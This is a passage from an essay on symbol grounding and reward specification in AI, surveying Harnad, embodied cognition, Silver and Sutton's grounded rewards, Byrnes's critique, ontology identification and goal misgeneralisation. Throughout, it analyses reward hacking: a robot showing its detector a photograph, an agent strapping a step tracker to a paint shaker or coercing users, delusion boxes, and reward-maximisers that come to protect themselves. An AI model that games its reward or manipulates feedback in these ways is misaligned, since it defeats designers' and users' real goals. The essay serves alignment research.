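Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, look like proof checking but leave a larger gap. Suppose a programmer tests a leap-year function on 2023, 2024 and 2025. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes all three tests but is wrong about 2100. A function that only looks up the three expected answers in a table also passes. The test suite can determine whether a program passes its tests, because that is a fact about symbols. But "a working program" is a task concept that also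 covers untested inputs and whatever the users need the program for.

More tests narrow the gap, and a formal proof can cover every possible input. But the proof only shows that the program meets its written specification, which may also leave something out. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that only requires the output to be in ascending order. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, but this is as easy to forget as the conditions missing from the Lego rule.

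### What a thermostat can do without

The third premise may well be true of a device that works perfectly. In a simple household thermostat, a metal strip bends as it warms and, at a set point, opens a switch that turns off the heating. The setting has derived meaning because people read the dial as a temperature, but the thermostat still keeps the house warm. It needs only a reliable connection between the bend of the strip and the temperature of the room. If sunlight falls on the strip, the connection breaks and the room gets cold, but the thermostat cannot break the connection itself.

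A learning thermostat like Lambert's might have such a means. Suppose its reward depends on a temperature sensor, and it can open a vent that blows warm air over that sensor. Warming the sensor is quicker than warming the room, so a policy that opens the vent may collect more reward. The sensor's reading has the same derived meaning as before, but the policy can now change the reading without changing the room's temperature. Derived meaning becomes a problem only when combined with the fourth premise.

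One can also deny that people are the only source of the link. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a detector shaped by training to carry information about cups might refer to cups even if nobody interprets it. The argument survives this objection if we change the third premise slightly to allow that a token may have a meaning of its own, but not necessarily the one the designer reads into it.

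### The cup and the photograph

For the fourth premise, suppose that the cup detector is 95% accurate in both directions. It fires at 95% of scenes with the cup on the shelf and at 5% of scenes without it. The robot's honest plan is to pick up the cup and put it on the shelf, which succeeds 80% of the time. Its expected reward is

$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.77$$

The robot could instead show the camera a photograph of a cup on a shelf. If the detector fires at the photograph 99% of the time, this plan earns an expected reward of 0.99 with no cup on the shelf. A policy that maximises expected reward will use the photograph.

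A more skilled robot would not change this, because even one that never dropped the cup would score only 0.95 with the honest plan. A detector that made no mistakes on ordinary scenes would not help either, since the honest plan would then score 0.80. With the original detector, the honest plan scores higher only if the photograph triggers the detector less than 77% of the time. Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem, because five such photographs among 10,000 test scenes without a cup would raise the false-alarm rate only from 5% to about 5.05%.

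The methods for noisy labels do not cover this case. Parac and colleagues assume that the probability of a proposition depends only on the output of its own sensor, whose error rates are fixed. If the cup is on the shelf in half of all scenes, their formula gives a probability of 0.95 whenever the detector fires, whether the robot has just put down a cup or picked up a photograph. This model is sensible for errors that happen regardless of what the robot is trying to do, but training on the detector's output favours whichever plan produces the errors that earn the most reward.

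The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a similar case in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). An AI's reward depends on images that show either smiling people with the word "happy" written across them or unsmiling people with the word "sad". The AI later becomes able to change the text. The word and the smile went together in all the original images, so those images could not determine which of the two the reward was about.

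Still, the word "finds" makes the fourth premise too strong. Trial-and-error learning reinforces only what the agent tries. If no photograph is within reach, or the robot never holds one up to the camera, it may go on shelving cups indefinitely. Its chance of discovering the photograph depends on which actions are available to it and how widely it explores or plans.

Experiments with learned labels have given mixed results. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a fixed set of labelled recordings to recognise basic propositions, such as whether the agent is at a red object. They then gave agents new tasks in the form of reward machines. The agents computed their own rewards from the network's labels and never saw the true labels or rewards during this training. Judged by the true labels, they visited a red, a green and a blue triangle in the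 right order every time. A simulated robot arm learned to hold a red box in the air and scored about twice as much as the best recording. These results suggest that optimisation does not always find the flaws in a learned labelling function.

For comparison, another network learned from the same recordings to predict the reward for each whole task directly. On the robot tasks, a policy trained on its predictions scored high by the network's estimates but close to zero by the true labels. The recordings contained few or no successful examples of the whole tasks, whereas an agent that has learned the basic propositions can combine them in new ways, as in Harnad's zebra example.

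These results suggest that what the fourth premise describes can happen but doesn't have to. The link still came from people, because the researchers hand-wrote the function that labeled the recordings. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* lists ambiguity in the propositions as a remaining risk.

### Grounded in the wrong concept

Harnad wants a system's symbols to have meaning independently of any interpreter, while a designer wants the system to pursue what the designer had in mind. A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other. An ordinary thermostat satisfies its owner, though its states have no meaning of their own. A robot could pass all of Harnad's tests and have a single concept that covers both cups and bowls. If its goal used this concept, the robot might put a bowl on the shelf when the designer meant a cup, even though its symbols were grounded.

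The agents in Steels's colour games can understand one another without sharing the colour categories of English speakers. They could succeed completely by Steels's standard and still misunderstand a person who asked for something turquoise. Taddeo and Floridi's stricter condition rules out supplying the system's meanings from outside, which is what a designer tries to do when specifying a reward.

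A robot could have exactly the designer's concept of a cup on a shelf and still not be trying to put one there. It might understand that a photograph of a cup is not a cup, and use the photograph anyway because it earns more reward. So full grounding would not guarantee the right goal, though a system that can tell cups from photographs at least gives the designer something better to base a reward on.

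### Reports and directions

Harnad's tests concern recognising, naming and describing things, but a reward also has to direct action. A report should fit the world, while a direction is meant to get someone to make the world fit it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, and explain it with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the shopper's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if the detective writes butter when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record.

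The cup detector's token is like the detective's record, so it is wrong about the shelf when the photograph triggers it. The rule that rewards the robot for the token is more like the shopping list, because its purpose is to get the cup onto the shelf. An instruction like this can be carried out or not, and it can be a good or bad one to give, but it can't be true or false.

A reward can therefore go wrong even if every report it relies on is correct. In the Lego case, better grounding of "underside" or "height" would not have helped, because the rule rewarded the wrong thing.

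Grounding still matters to rewards, despite the difference in direction of fit. The shopper and the detective both need "butter" to refer to butter. Likewise, CUP_ON_SHELF has to be about cups on shelves before rewarding it can direct the robot towards the designer's goal. An account of grounding could explain how the token comes to be about that state of affairs, but the designer would still have to decide whether that state is the right one to reward.

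## Embodied cognition and rewards taken from sensors

If the problem with symbols is that somebody has to interpret them, one response is to rely on them less. Researchers in embodied cognition hold that thinking depends on having a body that senses and acts, and several of them developed this idea as a criticism of the symbol systems that Harnad discussed. For rewards, this would mean taking the reward value from the physical consequences of a system's actions, without first translating them into propositions.

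### Brooks and the physical grounding hypothesis

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, set out the physical grounding hypothesis in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). It holds that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world, so it must be connected to that world through sensors and motors from the start. Brooks thought that such a robot would hardly need a symbolic description of its surroundings, because the world is its own best model and the robot can always sense it again.

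Herbert, one of the robots Brooks describes, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans. It ran simple behaviours in parallel and kept no central record of where the cans were. Its fingers closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between them, and the arm then pulled back. If a person placed a can in its hand, Herbert carried it off just as it would a can it had found.

Herbert did not learn from rewards, but a six-legged robot from the same laboratory learned to walk from feedback that was close to a reward. Pattie Maes and Brooks describe it in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors* (1990). A trailing wheel measured forward movement and supplied positive feedback, while touch sensors under the body supplied negative feedback when the robot sank to the floor. The robot needed no labelling function to decide what counts as walking.

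The designers still had to choose which consequences to measure. The trailing wheel measures its own rotation, which is normally caused by the robot moving forward, but a person could also spin it by hand. Anything that fits between Herbert's fingers can break the beam. These mismatches did little harm, since the walking robot could not reach back and turn the wheel.

### Barsalou's perceptual symbols

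The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou accepts that thought uses symbols but denies that they are arbitrary. According to *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999), when somebody looks at a chair, attention picks out parts of the resulting activity in the brain's sensory areas, and memory stores them. The brain can later reactivate these records without a chair in view. Records of many chairs build up a "simulator", which can simulate, for example, a chair seen from behind or one with a missing leg. For Barsalou, having the concept of a chair means having such a simulator. The brain also stores records of movements and inner states such as emotions.

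Barsalou explains one sense of truth in the same way. Suppose somebody says there is a balloon above a cloud. The listener simulates the scene, looks up, and compares the simulation with what they see. The statement counts as true if the two match.

A reward could also work this way. The system would hold a simulation of the goal and receive more reward the better its perceptions matched it, which is roughly what some image-based reward models do. This would remove the arbitrary token, but the comparison would use only what reaches the senses, so a good enough painting of a balloon above a cloud would match as well as the real thing.

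### Needs of one's own

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the enactive approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Varela and Thompson later developed a version that starts from the fact that a living thing must keep producing and repairing itself or die. Its surroundings can therefore be good or bad for it even if nobody interprets them. Their usual example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar is food for the bacterium because of how the bacterium stays alive, not because of anything in the sugar molecule alone.

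Thompson (1997), in *Symbol Grounding*, asks what makes a physical state a symbol in the first place, a question Harnad had left aside. Searle had argued that a physical state becomes a symbol only when an observer assigns it a formal interpretation. Thompson's counterexample is the genetic code, in which triplets of DNA bases specify amino acids. Thompson argues that these formal properties arise from the system's own physical interactions, so biologists discover them rather than assign them. Thompson uses the same argument to challenge the idea that a purely computational system could be alive.

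Müller argues that using symbols requires goals, and that a machine's goals always come from somebody else. Enactivists answer that an organism's most basic goal comes from its own organisation. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) makes a related objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière, that grounding begins with an organism whose surroundings matter to it.

The enactive approach suggests tying rewards to the system's own needs. Rewarding a robot for keeping its battery charged probably wouldn't satisfy an enactivist, because engineers chose the battery level as the thing to reward, and a robot with a flat battery stays intact and can be recharged. To satisfy an enactivist, the robot would have to fall apart if it failed to meet its needs, as a bacterium does.

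An organism with real needs can still make mistakes. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969) that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use as food, because its receptors respond to the molecules and not to their nutritional value. An enactivist can explain why this is a mistake: the chemical doesn't help keep the bacterium alive. This gives a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on an interpreter, which a reward function on its own lacks.

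The bacterium meets its own standard, but a designer wants the system to meet the designer's. Animal trainers face the same problem. Anuschka de Rohan described in the *Guardian* in 2003 how a dolphin named Kelly, at a marine centre in Mississippi, earned a fish for each piece of litter she brought to her trainers. Kelly kept a piece of paper under a rock at the bottom of the pool and tore off one small piece at a time to trade for a fish. Her hunger was intrinsic, but it gave her no reason to want the clean pool her trainers wanted.

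### Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

The modern version of the proposal still takes rewards from measurements but no longer requires the agent to be alive. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that the next generation of agents will learn mostly from their own experience, whereas language models have learned mostly from human text and preferences. They propose taking rewards from "grounded signals" in the environment, such as costs, exam results, energy consumption, health measurements and the number of likes a post receives.

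A single signal of this kind would not produce an agent that follows instructions, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and if the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results as the reward. The user can also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

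They call this a bi-level optimisation. They describe it in words, but it amounts to roughly the following:

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_\theta(g_t, c_t)\Big], \qquad \theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[F]$$

Here *g* stands for the measured signals, *c* for what the user has told the agent, and γ for the discount on later rewards. The numbers θ determine how the network selects and combines the signals. The agent searches for the policy π that earns the most reward for a given θ on the lower level, while the system searches for the θ whose policy gets the best user feedback *F* on the upper level. Since the lower level needs no human input, Silver and Sutton hope a little feedback can guide a great deal of learning.

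### Byrnes's objections

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in roughly this way, but argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan for steering it will fail. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent can take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise endlessly. In the terms used earlier, the paint shaker defeats the evaluator, because the tracker records steps that nobody took. Forced exercise produces accurate readings, so the fault in that case lies in the specification.

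Byrnes pictures the upper level as a pair of buttons marked "good" and "bad" that tune a hundred coefficients, one for each measured signal. If every setting rewards some dangerous behaviour, a situation Byrnes calls a "100-dimensional snake pit", a clever way of choosing between settings does not help.

This objection is strong if the network can change only the weight on steps. Suppose a walk adds 8,000 steps to the tracker and an hour on the paint shaker adds 100,000. Any positive weight favours the shaker, and a weight of zero stops rewarding walks as well. But the network can also combine signals, for instance by counting steps only while the user's pulse is raised. The shaker alone would then earn no reward, so Silver and Sutton's extra flexibility helps. It doesn't rule out the forced exercise, which raises the pulse too.

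In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver discusses the well-known example of a system that covers the world in paperclips because somebody asked it to make as many as possible. He suggests that a system responding to human distress would change course as soon as the paperclips began to upset people, though he adds that an enormous amount of research remains. Byrnes replies that user feedback and signs of distress are also measurements, and that an agent can improve them by coercing or altering people.

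Byrnes grants that developers can usually train an agent, see what goes wrong, switch it off and change the reward. This method fails only when an agent plans well enough to anticipate and prevent the intervention. In the comments on the essay, Byrnes expected AI companies to correct the dishonesty of early-2025 reasoning models very soon and without new ideas. This looks too optimistic, given that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found in 2026 that every frontier model they tested still gamed some of their tasks. Rewarding an agent only for short-term results would reduce its incentive to take control, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

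Byrnes also argues that an agent with rich experience of people could understand exactly what they want without any inclination to bring it about. For example, an agent that watches a man queue for an ice cream and get one learns what he wants and what happens to people who queue, but this gives it no reason to queue unless it already values ice cream. Most humans do care about one another, which Byrnes attributes to something in the brain's reward system that nobody yet understands.

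On X, Sutton replied to the essay. In a talk that Byrnes also quotes, Sutton asks whether people should feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* itself reasons in detail about systems that do not exist yet.

### Which link in the chain

The word "grounded" has shifted in meaning. In lecture slides on the history of AI, Sutton describes reward as "goals in terms of experience" and presents this as a step towards making AI more grounded. An agent's experience is what it senses and does, so a goal defined this way concerns the proximal signal, what arrives at the sensor. But a person who wants to be fitter cares about a distal state, a fact about their body that normally helps to cause the signal.

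When the user walks, the wrist swings, the tracker's accelerometer registers the movement, software converts it into a step count, and the network turns the count into a reward. As long as everything works normally, these events all occur together, so the rewards are equally consistent with the goal of getting the user to walk, swinging the wrist, moving the tracker or raising the count. Collecting more data of the same kind won't help distinguish these goals, because they all fit it perfectly.

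Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, express the mismatch mathematically. The designer's utility function $\dot u$ ranks sequences of states of the world. The agent never observes the states directly, only its own actions and its percepts, which include the reward. A standard agent's utility function just adds up the rewards it receives:

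$$\tilde u = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k$$

To compare the two functions, Everitt and Hutter convert the designer's utility into one that applies to what the agent has seen and done:

$$\hat u(\text{actions and percepts}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\dot u(\text{states}) \mid \text{actions and percepts}\big]$$

The symbol μ stands for the true environment, so $\hat u$ is the utility that the designer should expect given the agent's whole history. Both functions are scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one, and misalignment is defined as the average size of the difference $|\hat u - \tilde u|$ under the agent's actual behaviour.

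Since the history includes actions, $\hat u$ can differ between two histories with the same rewards. If the history shows that the agent strapped the tracker to a paint shaker, the expected benefit to the user drops to zero, however many steps the tracker reports. The sum $\tilde u$ is unaffected, because it depends only on the rewards. The agent may therefore already have the information needed to detect the trick, but using it requires an accurate model of the environment, which in practice the system has to learn.

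Ring and Orseau considered an extreme case of the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined ideal agents with a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's inputs and runs any program the agent chooses. An agent that maximises reward programs the box to show it the highest reward at every step. One that seeks a particular observation programs the box to display it, and one that seeks to predict its inputs uses the box to make them predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge keeps examining the world, because it has nothing to learn from inputs it wrote itself.

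They also considered an environment that can damage the agent's code. Under reasonable assumptions, the reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because it can get maximum reward from the box and only its own destruction could stop that. This is an odd counterpart to the enactive proposal, since the agent does protect itself, but only because it has stopped responding to anything its designer cared about.

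Real agents can earn reward from misleading observations without anything as powerful as a delusion box. In 2017, OpenAI's simulated robot hand earned reward by only appearing to grasp an object. The object's position affected the reward only through an image, a person's impression of that image, and a reward model that turned such impressions into a number. The hand produced the right image without the object being in the right position. The researchers added white lines that removed this ambiguity, but people were still judging images, so any other false grasp that looked right would also have earned the reward.

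### Happy humans and videos of happy humans

In *Value extrapolation partially resolves symbol grounding*, Stuart Armstrong accepts that an agent may be unable to tell which link in the causal chain its reward refers to. In his example, an AI has been trained on videos of happy humans, and its reward could mean either "make humans happy" or "make more videos of happy humans". Armstrong suggests that the AI hedge by keeping both readings and applying diminishing returns to each, so that the more it has achieved on one, the less it gains by doing more. It might then fill the universe with videos, but it would also make people happy.

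How much it would do for people depends on the form of the diminishing returns. Suppose that the AI spends a fraction *x* of its resources on people and the rest on videos, and that a given amount of resources produces a hundred times as much on the video reading. If it simply adds the two totals, it maximises

$$x + 100(1 - x)$$

and spends everything on videos. If it adds their square roots, the best value of *x* is 1/101, so people get about 1% of the resources. If it adds their logarithms, they get half. With logarithms the lower cost of videos makes no difference, and each reading's share equals the weight that the AI gives it.

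A commenter objected that this works only with two readings. A realistic model of the world allows exponentially many, so the weight on happy humans would be exponentially small. For example, 20 independent yes-or-no questions about what the reward means give 1,048,576 readings. If all had equal weight, each would get about a millionth of the resources.

Another commenter replied that a great many of those readings would be variants of "happy humans". If only one of the 20 questions affects whether people end up happy, half the readings are good enough. The first objection applies again if many of the questions matter, because only one reading in 1,024 is acceptable when ten questions must all have the right answer. The proposal's success therefore depends on how many ways there are to get human happiness wrong, and Armstrong admits that the essay's two readings greatly oversimplify what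 it would take to define "happy".

Equal weights are also an assumption. Another comment suggests building in a preference for interpretations in which a rewarding stimulus is evidence of something valuable, so that smiles matter because of the states of mind behind them. This would favour happy humans over videos without a separate argument for each case. The system would also have to represent those states of mind internally, and the reward would have to depend on that representation instead of the raw image.

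### What a body adds

Richer sensors do not remove the ambiguity, as a thought experiment in the 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* illustrates. Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose that millions of people receive an implant at birth, called a "sensorigraph", which makes sensory and motor recordings. A model trained on these recordings learns to predict the next few seconds from what came before, until it can generate streams of experience that nobody could distinguish from a real person's.

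The model would have far more information about the world's structure than a language model gets from text, but its data would still be proximal signals. In their published 2026 paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière still hold that reference requires neither a body nor several senses. Harnad disagrees, and in *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025) calls language models ungrounded tools, like dictionaries.

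A body lets a system intervene, whichever view of reference is right. Someone who only watches people walk while wearing trackers cannot tell whether the count depends on walking or on the tracker's movement. An agent with hands can find out by shaking the tracker while everyone sits still. The sensorigraph recordings would include some experiments like this, because people perform them, but the model could not choose new ones.

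Acting also provides feedback on the system's own representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with the robot's own posture and movements. Some internal states in these models persist through training because they help the robot achieve a particular result. They think this contributes more to reference than attaching a camera or a robot body to a finished language model.

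Several senses also supply more varied evidence. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on about 4,400 words, using ratings from more than 4,000 participants. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, and furthest on those that involve movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on visual features.

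A reward based on several sensors is harder to fake when they detect the same object in different ways. A camera and a pressure sensor in a robot's fingers share little except the object they respond to and the program that combines their readings. The robot could fool the camera by holding its hand in front of it, but this would not fool the pressure sensor. If a trick fools each of three sensors one time in ten, and the sensors fail independently, it fools all three only one time in a thousand. But adding sensors does not stop an agent that can alter the combined reading, because it does not need to fool the individual sensors.

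Interventions have a similar limit. An agent that learns by experiment how the tracker works also learns how to raise the count without any walking. The experiment shows which actions affect which links in the chain, but not which link the designer meant to reward. The designer can supply some of that information by deliberately breaking the chain during training. For example, somebody could shake the tracker while the user sits still and assign the result a reward of zero. This works only if the person assigning the reward has another way of knowing whether the user walked.

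## Pointing a reward at a concept the system has learned

An agent that experiments with a step tracker learns that walking and shaking the tracker can both raise the count. Its world-model, the set of internal variables it uses to predict its surroundings, may therefore include a variable that corresponds to the user walking. A designer could try to base the reward on that variable instead of the tracker's count. But learned variables have no labels, so someone would first have to work out which one corresponds to walking.

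### A machine that makes diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, explains the difficulty with an imaginary machine that has unlimited computing power and turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. An ontology here is the set of things that a model of the world treats as real. The diamond goal avoids the vagueness of "happy humans" in Armstrong's example, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

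The article starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its inputs and favours simple ones that predict well. The designer can interpret a program's output, because it is supposed to match the signal from AIXI's webcam, but has no general way to interpret the rest of the program. One program might contain an accurate model of every atom in the room, in a format that nobody knows how to search for carbon. If the designer rewarded pictures of diamonds instead, AIXI would arrange for its webcam to record such pictures.

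The designer could fix the format in advance, so that every hypothesis describes a world of classical atoms and the number 6 always marks carbon. Counting diamonds is then easy, but the real world contains nuclei and quantum fields, which no such hypothesis can describe directly. When experiments reveal them, the simplest hypothesis left is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the webcam. The machine would then try to make diamonds in the world that contains this computer, and according to Arbital, it is unclear how that would make it act in ours.

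A chemist would conclude that a carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons, and keep caring about diamonds. The article calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. Rebinding can also require a new decision about what to value. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal does not determine whether it counts. People face a similar question about chimpanzees, which have some, but not all, of the mental abilities that make us care about persons.

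This problem can arise even if the AI discovers no new physics. A realistic system would change how it represents diamonds whenever it found a more efficient way, so a designer who had located the right variable might lose track of it after further training.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treats the problem mathematically. An agent has a utility function *U* over the states of its model, then adopts a better model with different states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because *U* may be undefined in the new model. The agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about changes in the environment, and sensory inputs are only a proxy for those changes.

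The proposed solution is a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The agent values a new state by translating it back:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \phi(s)}\big[U(s')\big]$$

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction and tests how well each model can replace the other. The agent translates a state in the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back. This result should nearly match the new model's own prediction, and the two models should also predict nearly the same sensory inputs. An algorithm adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

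In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five cells. The best map the algorithm found matches the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It splits the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as one would hope. If its goal had been the third of the four cells, however, the new fourth cell would have a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. This may not be what the designer wanted, since the map depends only on the structure of the two models and not on why the third cell mattered.

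De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. The method also assumes that somebody could read the first model well enough to write *U* for it, which is not true of a model the agent has learned from experience.

### Wentworth's pointers problem

Humans have models of the world too, and an AI meant to serve them may never have shared their ontology. *The Pointers Problem*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020), starts from the observation that people value things they cannot observe. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out. They want the friend to be happy, not just to believe it, so what they value is a latent variable, a quantity that a model infers but does not observe.

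Wentworth models a human as an agent that chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{H}\big[u(Z) \mid a\big]$$

Here *H* is the human's model of the world, and *Z* stands for that model's latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. An AI meant to help the human has several options, each with a flaw.

The AI could show the human pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking. If the pictures of one world leave out a genocide there, the human may rank that world highly, and the AI may learn to keep genocides out of the news. The AI could instead describe its possible actions and maximise the human's expected utility for them. But then it would rely on the human's predictions, which may be poor, and some of its actions might not fit the human's model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern one. Finally,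 the AI could use its own, better model to predict *u(Z)*. But *Z* belongs to *H*, and the AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to it, for example if the human values the happiness of ghosts.

Wentworth thinks that many latent variables correspond to something real. "Tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree helps to predict others. The problem is to say when a variable has a real counterpart and how to find it. A reviewer of the essay compares this to de Blanc's problem of translating from an agent's old model to its new one, except that here the translation is from a user to an AI. The reviewer adds that people learn, so their values must already apply to more than one possible model of the world.

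### Several problems under one name

Readers took Wentworth's essay in different ways, and Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates five related problems.

People cannot evaluate options well enough for an AI to just maximise their judgements, so somebody has to specify what better judgement would be. Demski calls this the problem of amplified values. The compressed pointer problem is that nobody can write out all human values, so a designer needs a short specification that gets the system to learn the rest. Identifiability is also a problem, because many combinations of values and beliefs fit the same behaviour. For example, a man who loses every game of chess may be a bad player trying to win or a brilliant one trying to lose. Armstrong has shown that a preference for simple explanations does not settle such cases. Wentworth was mainly concerned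 with ontology mismatch. Even an AI that has learned human values may have an incentive to manipulate people into adopting values that are easier to satisfy.

Demski illustrates ontology mismatch with depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI models each of these problems and their links in detail but has no variable for depression. It should not adopt the cruder human model, and it should certainly not try to convince people that depression has been cured.

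Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and proposes that people should have reason to believe, by their own standards, that the AI's estimates track what they care about. We already trust a good psychiatrist this way, and may trust their judgement of how depressed somebody is more than our own.

The proposal sets a sensible standard, but it's hard to check whether an AI meets it. A comment under the essay points out that feedback on a system's outputs can't distinguish learning the intended concept from learning to model the feedback process. For example, an AI that tracks patients' recovery and one that tracks their doctors' opinions of it will give the same answers whenever the doctors are right.

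Another commenter doubts that losing a concept does much damage. Someone who stops believing in ghosts will probably go on protecting their family, because few of their values depended on ghosts. This argument is convincing for ghosts, but less so for a concept as central as "person", and it gives little reassurance about a system whose only goal depends on one variable.

### How genes could attach drives to learned concepts

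Brains seem to do something similar. People have innate social drives that respond to concepts they learned after birth. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022) calls the question of how this works a symbol grounding problem.

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns its world-model from scratch, mainly the cortex, and a "Steering Subsystem" in the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits the genes largely specify. Suppose an acquaintance named Rita makes a political remark that implies you are stupid. According to Byrnes, it hurts because people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired. Some pattern of activity in the cortex represents the remark, but the genes cannot specify a connection from that pattern to the drive, because the brain had no concepts of Rita or politics when it was forming. A learning process could make the connection, but something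 would have to calculate the correct training signal for it.

Byrnes's first sketch of a solution concerns geese. Newly hatched goslings become attached to an object they see during a short period, and then follow it around. It is almost always their mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes proposes the following mechanism:

1. The genes provide a trainable predictor, which Byrnes labels MOMMY. It receives visual information, and its output has a fixed connection to the Steering Subsystem.
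2. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude innate image detector looks for anything roughly mother-like. When it fires, it sends a training signal, and the predictor learns to give a high score to whatever the gosling is seeing.
3. After this period the training signal stops, and the predictor stays as it is.
4. Innate circuits reward the gosling for being near, and looking at, whatever scores highly.

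In this sketch the genes specify a detector, a time and an output connection. They don't need to describe a particular goose or locate her in the gosling's world-model. The detector can be crude because it only has to work for three hours, when the mother is usually the nearest large moving thing. After that it no longer affects the predictor, so the gosling cannot later change its idea of its mother by fooling the detector. A designer could use the same method by training a cup predictor under supervision and then freezing it, although a robot could still look for images that fool the frozen predictor.

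Freezing the predictor also causes a problem if the gosling's visual representations keep changing, because the same mother may later produce a pattern the predictor has never seen. A commenter raised this problem and noted that it would especially matter for an AI that keeps learning. Byrnes considers letting the predictor update itself whenever it is more than 95% confident, but suspects that it might gradually start to respond to noise.

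For human social instincts, Byrnes proposes a mechanism called a transient empathetic simulation. Over a lifetime, a predictor learns to send a cringe signal in response to the thought "my stomach is getting punched". The thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates some of the same neurons, so it produces a weaker cringe signal. The Steering Subsystem can interpret this signal because it arrives through a connection reserved for cringing. The signal provides evidence about another person's feelings, and an innate circuit can respond to it. The response need not be kind; for example, a simplified circuit for envy would issue a negative reward when the person is unhappy and the signal indicates that somebody else is happy.

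The brain would also need to distinguish these signals from feelings about oneself. Otherwise, learning would remove the response to other people's pain, because watching someone else get punched does not hurt. Byrnes suggests that another predictor could detect when the person is paying attention to someone else, and that the brain could then withhold the correction that would remove the response.

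Most of this is conjecture, though Byrnes cites experiments on rodents as establishing that groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can orchestrate innate social behaviour. Byrnes calls the account of the geese "casual speculation", and the case for transient empathetic simulations rests mostly on introspection, fit with the rest of Byrnes's model of the brain, and the lack of another explanation within that model. If Byrnes is right, a reward system can attach drives to learned concepts without searching the world-model for them. But evolution could adjust the drives over many generations, and the results include schadenfreude as well as compassion.

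### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Even an accurate reward can leave an agent with a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation by how a trained system behaves in a new setting. The system must be able to achieve the intended goal there, but its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. An agent that just gets stuck does not qualify. The definition does not require the agent to represent any goal internally.

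The best-known case is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

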